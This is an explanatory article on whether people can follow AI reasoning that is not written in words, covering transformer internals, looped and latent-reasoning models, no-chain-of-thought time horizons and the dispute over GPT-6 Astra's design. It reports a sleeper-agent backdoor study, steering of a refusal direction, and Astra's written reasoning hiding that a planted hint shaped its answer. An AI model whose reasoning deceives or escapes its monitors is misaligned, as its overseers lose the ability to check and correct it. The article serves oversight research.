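# Whether humans can understand AI reasoning that is not expressed in natural language

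## What does it mean for an AI to reason without words, and for a person to understand it?

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are computer programs that continue text. Given a question, a model produces its answer one short piece at a time, and all its work between pieces is arithmetic on long lists of numbers. While working out an answer, many current models also write notes that people can read. Reasoning that the model doesn't write down stays in the numbers, and researchers call it latent reasoning. How far people can follow it depends partly on the model's design and partly on what one counts as understanding.

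### From a question to an answer

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, a neural network design from 2017 that works on numbers rather than directly on words. When someone asks a model "What is the currency of the country where Mount Fuji stands?", software first cuts the text into tokens, which Quanta Magazine's *To Make Language Models Work Better, Researchers Sidestep Language* describes as whole words, fragments of words or single characters. The model then replaces each token with a list of numbers, called its embedding. Each list has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

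The lists pass through a stack of layers (OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 has 96). Most researchers who study the inside of these models now describe this process in the terms that *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) set out. Each token position has a running list of numbers, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream, calculates something and adds the result back in. What a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

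A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, so that something about "Fuji" can reach the end of the question. The other part, a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately, and often supplies stored facts. If *h*ₗ is the residual stream after layer *l*, and *h*′ₗ is the stream once attention has added its share, then

*h*ₗ = *h*ₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(*h*ₗ₋₁) + MLPₗ(*h*′ₗ)

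The stream at any height is therefore the original embedding plus the sum of everything the layers below have added.

For the Mount Fuji question, one might guess that an early layer joins "Mount" to "Fuji", a middle layer adds something that stands for Japan, and a later one adds something for the yen. A final calculation, the unembedding, turns the last position's list of numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary, which has about 50,000 tokens in the older model GPT-2. The software then picks a token with a high score, in this case "yen". If the guess is right, the model has reasoned in two steps without the word "Japan" appearing anywhere.

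An activation, also called an internal or hidden state, is the list of numbers that a network holds at one point in its computation. The residual stream at "Fuji" after layer 40 is one example. Anyone who has the model's files can print these numbers, but the printout is of little use. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the residual stream's whole space, and every layer's weights to match, would change the numbers in the stream without changing the model's behavior. So no single number in the list has a fixed meaning of its own. Researchers have had more success interpreting directions, which are patterns across many entries. They call a direction a feature when they take it to stand for one concept.

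### What changes when the model writes things down

After the model produces a token, the software adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Reasoning models rely heavily on this loop to write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) gives the example of a model finding two numbers that add up to 10 and multiply to 21. The model tries 5 and 5, writes that their product is 25, and then tries 3 and 7. Once the model has written "25", the number is part of the input, and every layer can use it, starting with the first.

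That matters because within a single run information only travels upwards. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, illustrate the problem with a man who takes a day off, pulls out his fishing pole and drives to "the bank". In work by Lepori and colleagues on Google's Gemma 2 9B, the shallow layers at such a word held a mixture of river bank and money bank, and only the deep layers settled on the river. When the model then processes a question about whether this bank has a cash machine, its shallow layers have no access to the settled reading and can drift off towards money. Writing "he is at the river" would put the conclusion back at the bottom of the stack, where all the layers can reach it. (Mozer and colleagues regard this as a cop-out for inferences that people make without thinking, and would rather change the architecture.)

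Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) drew a hopeful conclusion from the same fact in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* for anyone who wants to oversee these systems. A transformer has to use its chain of thought as working memory on any task that needs a long enough series of steps, so some of its reasoning on hard tasks must appear in text. They cautioned that a model could in principle use ordinary words with private meanings, though training on human writing makes that unlikely by default, and that the text can leave out relevant reasoning. The model runs through its full stack of layers to produce each token, and the text doesn't record that computation. In Raschka's example, the written line gives the product of 5 and 5 but not how the model multiplied them.

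*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation that can take place between one readable point and the next. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the paper calculates upper bounds of 4,490 steps for the smallest and 11,662 for the largest. Each step is an operation such as one addition or one multiplication, so the figures don't directly measure how many thoughts could occur between readable points. They are useful for comparing model designs. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) notes that the depth of a standard transformer is proportional to its number of layers, if written tokens count as readable and hidden states count as unreadable.

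### Ordinary models, looped models and models that pass vectors forward

Wordless reasoning occurs in three settings, and public discussion often runs them together.

The most common kind of AI that reasons without words is the ordinary model just described. It computes silently through the same number of layers for every token, however hard the question is, so a difficult problem gets more computation only if the model writes more.

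A looped transformer lengthens this silent part by running some or all of its layers more than once before it produces a token. Researchers call the technique recurrent depth. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues describe a model they trained, which has two opening layers, a block of four that can repeat, and two closing layers. With one pass through the block it has eight layers, and with 25 passes it has an effective depth of 104. Raschka describes a more modest case, the small open model Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its 22 layers exactly twice, for 44 in all.

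A looped model can still write out a chain of thought, because the loops run before each token, as Raschka explains. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...*, wrote mistakenly that the final answer is a looped model's only natural-language output. The more reasonable worry is that a model with more silent computation per token needs to write less. Without written reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, reportedly a looped model, can solve tasks roughly four times as long as the next best OpenAI model can, according to *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*.

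The third setting is a latent reasoning model, which feeds its own activations back as input instead of writing out steps. The best-known early example is Coconut, which Shibo Hao and colleagues built at Meta in 2024 from a small version of GPT-2. An ordinary model converts its final hidden state into a token, then converts that token into an embedding for its next input. During its reasoning phase, Coconut skips both conversions and uses the hidden state itself as the next input. On one test of logic, it matched the 98.8% accuracy of a version of GPT-2 that wrote out its reasoning, with about a tenth as many tokens. On elementary mathematics, it scored 34%, compared with 43% for the version that wrote out its reasoning.

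Reasoning in vectors instead of words is attractive because a vector could carry more information than a token. A choice among 50,000 tokens carries at most about 16 bits, and a passage quoted in *An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures* suggests that a vector could transmit over 1,000 times more. *Reflections on Neuralese*, an essay on Coconut, warns that practical systems are unlikely to reach this theoretical maximum.

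A human reader loses more with latent reasoning than with looping. A looped model goes longer without producing readable text, but it must still reach the top of its stack and emit a token before the next position begins. In a latent reasoning model, each step adds another full pass through the stack, so ten steps in a 12-layer model put 120 layers between one readable word and the next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues reach this kind of result only by assuming that people cannot read the vectors in between, and they acknowledge that this assumption may be wrong. Raschka describes a mixed design from August 2026 that writes each token as usual but also passes the previous position's final hidden state to the next run, so the model produces an unreadable text alongside the readable one.

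The popular name for the unreadable text is "neuralese". The term goes back to *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017), which studied small programs that learn to cooperate by sending each other vectors, or lists of numbers. In one game, two cars that cannot see each other exchange vectors to avoid crashing at an intersection. An observer who reads the vectors cannot tell whether the cars are reporting their coordinates or just announcing when they enter and leave the crossing, so the researchers set out to translate the messages. Later writers applied the term to language models. *Reflections on Neuralese* uses it for Coconut's vectors, and Kahn uses it for the output of the repeated block in a looped transformer. It is now used loosely for any information that networks pass on as activations instead of human language. A report that a model "uses neuralese" can therefore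 mean that it computes for somewhat longer between written words, or that it has stopped writing its reasoning down, which makes a large difference to anyone who wants to check its work.

### Testing a claim about an activation

Suppose a researcher suspects that the residual stream at "Fuji", halfway through the model's layers, encodes Japan, and that the model uses this to arrive at the yen. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains several standard ways to check this and what each can and cannot establish.

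The easiest method is a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as its input. The researcher collects activations from many sentences about Japanese and American landmarks, trains the probe to tell the two groups apart, and tests it on landmarks that were not in the training data. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the country, but this does not show that the model uses that information. A powerful probe may even learn to make the distinction itself, from a pattern the model never used. One safeguard is to train a second probe on random labels and trust the first only to the extent that it is more accurate than the second.

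To learn whether the model uses the information, one has to interfere with it. In ablation the researcher wipes out part of an activation, by putting zeros, an average or random noise in its place. A finer version removes only the direction *w* that the probe found and leaves everything else alone:

*h*_new = *h* − (*h* · *w* / ‖*w*‖²) *w*

If the model can no longer answer "yen", the answer depended on something along that direction. If it still answers "yen", the result is ambiguous, because networks often store the same information in more than one place.

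Patching copies an activation from one run into another. The researcher asks the same question about Mount Rushmore, for which the answer is the dollar, saves the activation at "Rushmore", and pastes it in at "Fuji" while the model works on the original question. Suppose the model's preference for "dollar" over "yen" scores −4 in the Fuji run, +4 in the Rushmore run, and +3 in the Fuji run after the patch. The patch has then moved the score by 7 out of a possible 8, a recovery of about 0.88, where 1 would mean that the pasted activation carries the whole difference. The patch might still have carried "dollar" rather than "America", so a careful researcher would also ask the patched model which language people speak in the country where Mount Fuji stands. If it answers "English", the evidence that the activation carries the country is much stronger.

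In steering, a researcher adds a direction to the residual stream while the model runs. A simple way to do this is to average the activations for American landmarks, subtract the average for Japanese ones, and add the difference at "Fuji" to see whether the answer shifts towards the dollar. In the best-known real case, Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single direction could push a model towards or away from refusing requests. Barez and colleagues point out that the model may also represent refusal in other ways.

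Ablation, patching and steering are causal tests of an interpretation. In each, researchers change an activation and check whether the model's behaviour changes as the interpretation predicts. An interpretation that has passed none of these tests is still a hypothesis.

### Four things that a person who understands can do

There is no agreed definition of understanding a neural network. As a practical test, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that someone who understands a piece of a model's reasoning should be able to answer questions about it. A stricter test would require the person to predict what the system will do, explain how it does it, change the result by a chosen intervention, and teach someone else to do the same.

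Very small models show what it looks like to have all four. Given the sequence A B C A B, a transformer tends to continue with C. Elhage and colleagues worked out how a model with only two layers, and no MLPs, does this. An attention component in the first layer records at each position which token came just before it. At the final B, a component in the second layer, the induction head, attends to a position whose recorded previous token is B, finds the C there and copies it. This explanation fits in a paragraph, and a reader who follows it can predict the model's behaviour on a new repeated sequence and say what would happen if either component were disabled. Ablation experiments support the account. Barez and colleagues report that the mechanism is more complicated in larger models, where the parts that researchers identify for a given behaviour typically account for 60 to 80% of its variation.

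In larger systems, a person can have one of these abilities without another. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues studied a "sleeper agent", a model trained to behave well until a trigger, such as the year 2024, appears in its input, and then to follow a harmful hidden policy. They built a detector from the model's activations on a few question-and-answer pairs, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered yes and no. It separated triggered inputs from harmless ones with a score above 99% on AUROC, a standard measure on which guessing gives 50%. A person can use this detector to predict when the model is about to misbehave without knowing how the trigger activates the hidden policy.

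An engineer can also control a behaviour without being able to explain it. For example, they can add the refusal direction and get refusals without knowing which layers produce that direction in normal use or what else depends on it. Conversely, finding and confirming a mechanism does not automatically give reliable control over the behaviour, a point for which Barez and colleagues cite 2023 work by Hase and others. This is partly because other components can take over when someone disables the one under study. An explanation can also be persuasive but false, and researchers often check whether people find explanations clear but less often check whether they match the computation.

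Teaching is the easiest ability to overlook. Someone who has worked with one model every day for a year may sense which requests it will get wrong but be unable to tell a colleague how they know, so the skill is lost when they leave. A colleague can also learn the recipe for steering refusals from a page of instructions and reproduce the effect exactly, even if neither they nor their teacher can explain it. The learner therefore has to be able to handle new cases alone, and it matters whether they learned to predict what the model will do, to explain it, or only to follow the recipe.

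## How much reasoning do current models do without writing it down?

The more reasoning a model leaves unwritten, the more of its work people can follow only by learning to read its activations. Researchers measure this unwritten reasoning by having the model write only its answer and recording which problems it can still solve. They report the result as a no-CoT (no chain-of-thought) time horizon, which is how long a person would need to complete tasks that the model solves with a 50% success rate under this restriction.

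### Minutes of human work in a single answer

*Think Fast*, a paper from June 2026, measured this horizon with a large set of tests. Its main set has 31 benchmarks with short answers, including arithmetic, competition mathematics, science questions, chess puzzles, sudoku and the detection of sabotage in an AI agent's record of actions. Six further benchmarks call for longer output, such as a computer program. Each problem comes with an estimate of how long a person would take. The researchers then fit an S-shaped curve to the model's successes and failures, which one can write as

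*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do a task, and *p* is the share of tasks of that length that the model solves, corrected for lucky guesses. The horizon *h* is the value of *t* at which *p* is one half. The exponent *k* sets how steeply *p* falls as tasks get longer.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a horizon of 3 minutes on this measure. Using models from 2019 to April 2026, the researchers forecast that horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and estimated 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September 2026 they ran the same tests on GPT-6 Astra and published the results as *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*. They told the model to give its final answer as the first token and checked that it had produced no hidden reasoning text. They estimate that Astra's horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes, within a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour.

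The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, got a similar figure using only mathematics competition problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the institute measured 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute cautioned that Astra's training data may have included some of the problems, which could have inflated its score.

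The scores on individual tests show where the improvement lies. All of these are for answers without written reasoning:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract pattern puzzles) | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (a harder version) | 1% | 55% |
| Following a chain of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
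| KenKen (arithmetic grid puzzles) | 3% | 15% |

In the lookup test, each answer points to the next entry to look up. Astra made no errors, even on ten-step chains, but it failed most sudoku and KenKen questions, which people normally solve by filling in a grid and crossing out possibilities.

### Why the estimate needs ten invented benchmarks

Estimating the task length at which a model succeeds half the time (*h*) requires long tasks that the model usually fails. The *Think Fast* tests have too few of these for Astra, which scored 98% or more on ten benchmarks. Many of its failures were on short puzzles, so the fitted curve is almost flat. Fitting only the real results gives an *h* of 150 minutes and a slope (*k*) of 0.28. Taken literally, these values would mean that Astra solves about a third of the problems that take a person 25 hours, without writing down any working. The 95% confidence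 interval for *h* starts at 13 minutes and has no upper limit.

The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks that would take people from 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. This lowers the horizon to about 19 minutes and doubles *k* to 0.55. On this steeper curve, Astra solves 80% of tasks that take a person a minute and a half, and about 22% of those that take three hours.

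A commenter objected that the curve fitted to the real results doesn't predict those zeros, and asked for evidence to justify them. The researchers replied that Astra already fails many much shorter tasks, and that they would be surprised if it could do 32 hours of human work in one step. It therefore seems safe to assume some failures on long tasks, but how many to add is still unclear. Adding one imaginary benchmark of 32-hour tasks gives an estimate of 1.6 hours, while adding twenty, with tasks starting at one hour, gives 13 minutes. Leaving out all the benchmarks on which Astra's accuracy barely varies gives 9 minutes, which is probably too low because it discards the tests on which Astra did best.

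The comparison with GPT-5.5 (3 minutes against 15 to 40) is also less exact than it looks, because GPT-5.5's own interval runs from 50 seconds to 62 minutes. The rise in accuracy on identical questions is much stronger evidence of a jump than the change in horizon.

Astra's ability also varies widely between tasks, so a 30-minute horizon doesn't mean that it can silently do everything a person could do in half an hour. Sixteen of the benchmarks give a usable horizon for Astra when taken separately. These horizons range from 15 seconds for KenKen to 2.6 hours for spotting sabotage in an agent's actions, with a median of 2 to 3 minutes.

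### Long chains and parallel work

Problems that take a person a long time don't always need many successive steps. Some need many separate checks, which a network can make at the same time, and others become easy for anyone who recognises the type. Rohan Subramani wrote 24 questions to isolate successive steps. Most of them require the model to find one fact before it can look for the next. He had suspected that contamination explained Astra's result in mathematics, and new questions could rule that out.

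One question asks for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after. Without writing out any reasoning, Astra answered correctly every time and GPT-5.6 Sol 30% of the time. Subramani then lengthened the question by replacing "Belgrade" with the last national capital downstream on the Danube, and Astra's accuracy fell to 70%. Replacing "the Danube" with the longest river through Ulm lowered it to 62%, and replacing "Ulm" with Albert Einstein's birthplace lowered it to 20%. Sol scored between 0 and 4% on these three longer versions.

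Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five steps when some of the facts are fairly obscure, compared with two or three for Sol. He ran each question only 20 to 50 times, and a model can sometimes guess the end of a chain without completing it. But Astra's accuracy falls as the chain grows, as one would expect if it were working through the steps, and memorised answers can't explain its success on questions he had just invented. He notes that a person who knew the facts would need less than two minutes for the questions Astra gets wrong. Astra can therefore fail a two-minute task because it requires too many silent steps, yet solve many mathematics problems that take people far longer.

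A model can also use filler tokens to compute more without writing a longer chain of thought. *Think Fast* added a meaningless count ("1, 2, 3...") to the end of each question and again allowed Astra to write only the answer. Adding 500 numbers raised its accuracy by 12 points, from 77%, in competition mathematics and by about 4 points on graduate-level science questions. But on a numerical test of strategic scheming, a count to ten lowered accuracy by 14 points.

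The numbers contain no information about the problem, but each one adds a position at which every layer runs again. Those positions can hold intermediate results, which the model can retrieve through attention when it produces its answer. Information still travels only upwards through the layers, so the longest possible chain of steps hardly changes, and the gain must come from doing more work in parallel. A reader who sees only the question, the numbers and a correct answer cannot tell what that work was.

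### Repeated layers and the dispute over Astra

Recurrent depth, unlike filler, makes the chain of silent steps itself longer. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives a small example. Take a model with four layers and run the middle two three times. The data pass through layers 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 4, which makes eight steps:

1 + (3 × 2) + 1 = 8

Some working models go much further. ByteDance's Ouro-Thinking 2.6B runs its 48 layers four times, for 192 steps, according to Raschka.

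Simply making a model bigger does far less for its depth. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* gives an approximate formula for the longest unreadable computation in a standard transformer with *L* layers, *d* numbers per position and a text of *s* tokens:

depth ≈ *L* × (4 log₂ *d* + log₂ *s* + 17)

With 16,384 numbers per position and about a million tokens of text, that comes to 93 steps per layer. Doubling the count of numbers per position raises it to 97. Running every layer twice instead raises it to 186.

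Looping a model's layers reuses the same weights, so it adds no room to store knowledge. In a 2025 study that Raschka describes, looping barely changed how much a model could memorise but improved its results on multi-step mathematics. Developers also have a financial reason to use looping. *SMELT*, a September 2026 paper, estimated that looped models need 7 to 18% less training computation to reach the same quality.

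On 1 September 2026, two days before Astra's release, The Information reported that OpenAI had built the model with recurrent depth. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that, if true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (quoted in Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that the depth of the company's current models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". He didn't say whether Astra uses recurrent depth, and OpenAI hasn't officially confirmed the report.

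If Pachocki's figure is accurate, Astra does not think at length in vectors and write down only its conclusions, which was the most alarming reading of the report. Astral Codex Ten uses invented numbers to argue that if GPT-4 had 120 layers and looping gives Astra the equivalent of 180, the effect on oversight is no worse than that of building a plain 180-layer model. It adds that nobody objected when earlier models grew deeper. However, OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's depth. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* adds that the models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were.

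Subramani suspects that looping helps silent reasoning more than the step count suggests. Suppose a model stores the fact that Ulm lies on the Danube in a lower layer, but only works out that the question is about Ulm in a higher one. An ordinary transformer can't then go back to the lower layer for the fact, but a looped model passes through that layer again and can use it. This hypothesis would fit Astra's results on his chained questions. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* nevertheless guesses that a looped model is slightly easier to monitor than a plain model of equal depth, because sharing weights limits what the layers can do.

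Much of the alarm was about later models. Greenblatt worried that OpenAI might have trained Astra to use many loops and then restricted it to a few, which would let the company raise the number under competitive pressure. Even if it hadn't, he feared a race among companies towards deeper loops. The news site Forkast reported that Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organisation Redwood Research, warned that scaling up opaque recurrence could destroy people's ability to monitor models through their chains of thought. Several experts told Kahn that the precedent troubled them more than Astra did, a concern that the size of Astra's loop doesn't resolve. Redwood Research has proposed that companies regularly publish externally verified information about how much latent reasoning their designs allow, which would at least let outsiders see whether that amount is increasing.

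### Why Astra writes less

OpenAI agrees that Astra's reasoning has become harder to monitor. To measure this, OpenAI had a second model read Astra's chain of thought and answer a question about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint planted in the task had changed Astra's answer. This monitor did worse with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of written reasoning. Most of the gap was due to Astra writing shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly empty. On several tests, the gap largely disappeared when OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length.

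On two tests it didn't. In one, which used health questions, the planted information shifted Astra's answers, but the written reasoning presented the conclusion as if Astra had reached it independently. Such reasoning reads well but leaves out part of what caused the answer. But monitors that saw only actions and final answers did better with Astra than with Sol, partly because Astra's answers mentioned the planted information more often.

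The company told Axios that it had not intended Astra to write out its reasoning less often. Pachocki said in his first response that the ability to monitor chains of thought was declining "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". A few days later, *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) gave three such reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and software tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models have also become better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Finally, better initial training has made them much smarter even when they write no reasoning.

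Raschka finds it plausible that stronger models write out less reasoning because they make fewer false starts, just as a well-prepared student uses less scrap paper in an exam. He notes that the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna writes 80% more tokens than Sol for similar results, and he doubts that anyone considers Sol much less interpretable for that reason.

Subramani doesn't consider greater intelligence an explanation. He thinks something specific must let the model retrieve and combine more facts before it writes, and that looping could be that mechanism. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* calls the cause unclear, but says the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant contributor. OpenAI's most direct statement on architecture covers only Astra's ability to control the form and content of its chain of thought on request. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural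 changes don't account for the increase in that ability, which rose together with silent problem-solving but is separate from it.

The timing gives the critics some support. According to Subramani, no-CoT horizons had been doubling about once a year, but the UK institute's figures show that they rose more than eightfold between Sol and Astra. That increase is too fast to fit the old trend, but new training methods could have caused it as easily as loops. Settling the question would require comparing two models that differ only in whether their layers repeat.

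The cause of Astra's unwritten reasoning matters more for future models than for reading Astra, because a step that Astra gets right without writing it down is missing from the text either way. If loops are responsible, developers can remove them or limit their number. If Pachocki is right, stronger models will tend to write less whatever their design, and people will have to rely more on what they can learn from activations.

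Astra still has to write out its reasoning to solve hard problems. OpenAI gave it mathematics problems as a side task during programming work, choosing problems that normally take it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens of reasoning, and found no sign that it could solve them without visible working.

### Written reasoning that is no longer ordinary English

Some reasoning is written down but hard to read. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) lists drift away from legible English and the shift to latent reasoning as separate threats. Also in 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that OpenAI's o3 used words such as "disclaim", "overshadow" and "vantage" in its chain of thought in ways that made little sense given their usual meanings. Other models have developed their own jargon, and some Chinese models reason in a mixture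 of English and Chinese, as Astral Codex Ten notes.

Drift of this kind would partly undo a lucky gain in how well people can understand models' reasoning. *How AI is learning to think in secret* observes that each GPT model up to GPT-4 was more capable and harder to understand than the last, but that models then began to improve by writing longer reasoning that people could read.

How much a reader loses depends on what has changed. Missing words often matter little to someone who knows the subject. In an example that OpenAI published, GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out how fast particles must travel for two-thirds of them to reach a detector wall, when one-third arrive at a Lorentz factor of 20 (a measure of how close they are to the speed of light). Under an awkward formatting instruction, Sol reduced its working to little more than this:

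20 × ln 3 ÷ ln(3/2) ≈ 54.2

A physicist can rebuild the argument from that line, because the share of unstable particles that survive falls exponentially with distance. They could also predict the answer for a different starting speed and spot a mistake.

Words that have changed their meaning are more of a problem, because a sentence full of them may look readable but mislead the reader, and no textbook gives the new meanings. To learn what "overshadow" now means, someone would have to collect many uses of it, guess the meaning, and check the guess against what the model does next. This is slow, but it requires only the text, and the person can write down the result for a colleague.

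The UK AI Security Institute found Astra's raw reasoning more compressed than that of Sol or GPT-5.5. People can generally understand it, but it more often contains phrases with no clear meaning. The institute expects that some of these would make sense with more context, such as the name of a category in OpenAI's internal rules, and that others would not.

Opaque serial depth, as *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* defines it, doesn't capture this problem. It counts a chain of thought as readable if the model first learned its tokens from human writing, even if later training has made the text illegible in practice. A model could therefore have a low depth and still write notes that nobody can follow. The institute based its findings on single exchanges, but it has preliminary evidence that Astra's reasoning becomes less legible late in a long task, when a person also has more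 earlier work to check.

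## Is there a reason in principle why people could or could not follow it?

A reader who wants to learn what "overshadow" means in a model's notes can collect sentences that contain it. A list of 4,096 numbers gives the reader much less to start from. Some researchers doubt that people will ever fully follow reasoning that happens only in such lists, because it might take too much work or because the ideas themselves may be beyond human understanding.

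### Not yet understood, or beyond human understanding

Philosophers of science faced this problem earlier, with computer simulations. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person who doesn't, at the time, know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the steps that matter for justifying the result. He called the process essentially epistemically opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. A network that nobody has understood yet is opaque in the first sense, and research may change that unless the network is also essentially opaque to humans.

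Taken strictly, this definition makes every large language model essentially opaque. A model with 10 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) does roughly 20 billion additions and multiplications for each token. A person who checked one every second would need more than 600 years for one token. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) describes neural networks as fully transparent in a mathematical sense, because anyone can write out the formula, but says the formula generally has no interpretation that would help a person see how its parts contribute to the output.

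The strict reading may require too much, however. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) notes that Humphreys's "impossible" is practical rather than logical, since it depends on a person's limited time, money and computing power. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that Humphreys does not make clear which elements are relevant. If they are single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that each one matters. Larger units, such as the state of a simulated climate on a given date, do matter, but a scientist can know a good deal about them.

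In *Grounds for trust* (2019), Durán and Formanek tried to repair the definition by calling a process opaque when a person can't survey all the steps that justify its result. Beisbart compares this with the four-colour theorem, the theorem that four colours are enough for any map. Its proof relies on a computer to check more than 1,000 cases, too many for anyone to work through by hand, but a mathematician can follow the overall plan.

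Beisbart himself proposes that a method is opaque to the extent that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This graded definition suits language models better. Nobody will ever follow all 20 billion operations, so understanding a model depends on whether they form larger units that a person can grasp, as the cases in a proof do.

### How much an activation can hold

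Activations can hold far more information than words. This makes latent reasoning attractive, but it is also a reason to doubt that people could follow it, because words may carry too little information to describe what happens inside the model. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits, while an activation of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers can hold up to 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits.

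Both figures are ceilings. Text stays well below its own, because grammar and context make many words predictable. An activation stays below its ceiling partly because most of the 16 bits in each number record very fine differences, which later layers may not be able to tell from noise. Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, therefore count only reliable bits. For *T* reasoning steps, each made of *g* vectors with *d* numbers, and *B* reliable bits per number, they put the limit at

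usable information ≤ *T* × *g* × *d* × *B*

A vector of 4,096 numbers with one reliable bit each can hold at most 4,096 bits, not 65,536. The actual amount may be far lower, because numbers that rise and fall together repeat the same information, and Chen and colleagues point out that some of the content may be noise or accidental correlation. If a model only has to store the fact that Mount Fuji is in Japan, picking one country out of 200 takes fewer than 8 bits, however many numbers encode the answer.

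People can use many tokens to translate one vector. At 16.6 bits each, about 250 tokens could carry 4,096 bits, and about 4,000 could carry the full 65,536. Ordinary prose is less dense and would take several times as long, but a person could still read it. However, the model produces another vector at every layer for every token, and nobody can read a long document for each. So the bandwidth argument rules out reading a complete transcript, but it doesn't show that the part that decides the answer is too large to put into words.

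### Ideas that have no word

A short description doesn't help a reader who lacks the concepts it uses. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that follows every molecule in a glass of water. The computer would produce only a "mountain of computer tape", and nobody could find the water's temperature or turbulence in it without already having those concepts. Physicists had them, but people may first have to invent the concepts needed to interpret the numbers in a language model.

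Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) centre their argument in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* on the idea that human concepts and machine concepts are two sets that only partly overlap. Their example of something outside the human set is move 37 in the second game that DeepMind's program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised experts, and AlphaGo went on to win. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the move came from a general pattern that people have yet to understand.

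Hewitt and colleagues also distrust apparent matches between human and machine concepts. In 2017 OpenAI found that a single unit in a network tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it a "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would rather write *sentiment* with a small M for "machine", as a reminder that the network's category probably differs from the human one in unknown ways. Someone who predicts the network's behaviour from the ordinary meaning of "sentiment" will sometimes be wrong.

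The paper assumes that human and machine concepts differ, and doesn't try to measure the difference. It also concedes that a long description in ordinary language may be possible for any concept, but objects that long descriptions are clumsy. Without the word "house", people would have to describe one each time they mentioned it, and couldn't form "houseboat" or "courthouse". This is a good reason to coin new words, which researchers have begun to teach to models, but it doesn't show that any concept is impossible to explain.

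A stronger version comes from a 2017 paper by Alvarado and Humphreys, which *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) discusses. They observed that some representations inside machines have features that match no familiar linguistic concept, and asked whether some of these are "permanently unknowable". Hewitt and colleagues also leave room for this possibility, since they say a new word succeeds only if a learner can grasp its meaning with help. But it is hard to see how anyone could establish that a particular representation is unknowable, because a concept that no human could learn would look just like one that nobody has yet found a way to teach.

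Some reasoning is hard to put into sentences even when its subject is familiar. A person may mentally rotate one of two drawings to check whether they show the same object, and a model might do something similar with several shapes at once. Reading the word that the model is about to produce would reveal its answer but not the rotation. A short animation could show the rotation, and the sentence "it turned the left shape a quarter-turn clockwise" would let someone predict the result without following every intermediate position. This is a reason to use pictures and mathematics as well as words. The reasoning would be harder to follow if the model manipulated something in hundreds of dimensions that no drawing can represent.

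Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, goes further and treats hidden states as the main place where reasoning happens, with the written text as a partial view of them. Wang writes that these states "need not be fully verbalizable", but the phrase is part of the paper's definition of a reasoning state, so it allows for reasoning that can't be put into words without showing that any exists. Some of the evidence Wang cites even suggests that hidden reasoning can be put into words. For example, in some experiments models recall and use the linking fact in a two-step question without writing it out, and that fact, like "Japan" in the question about Mount Fuji, is easy to state.

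### What training does to a model's concepts

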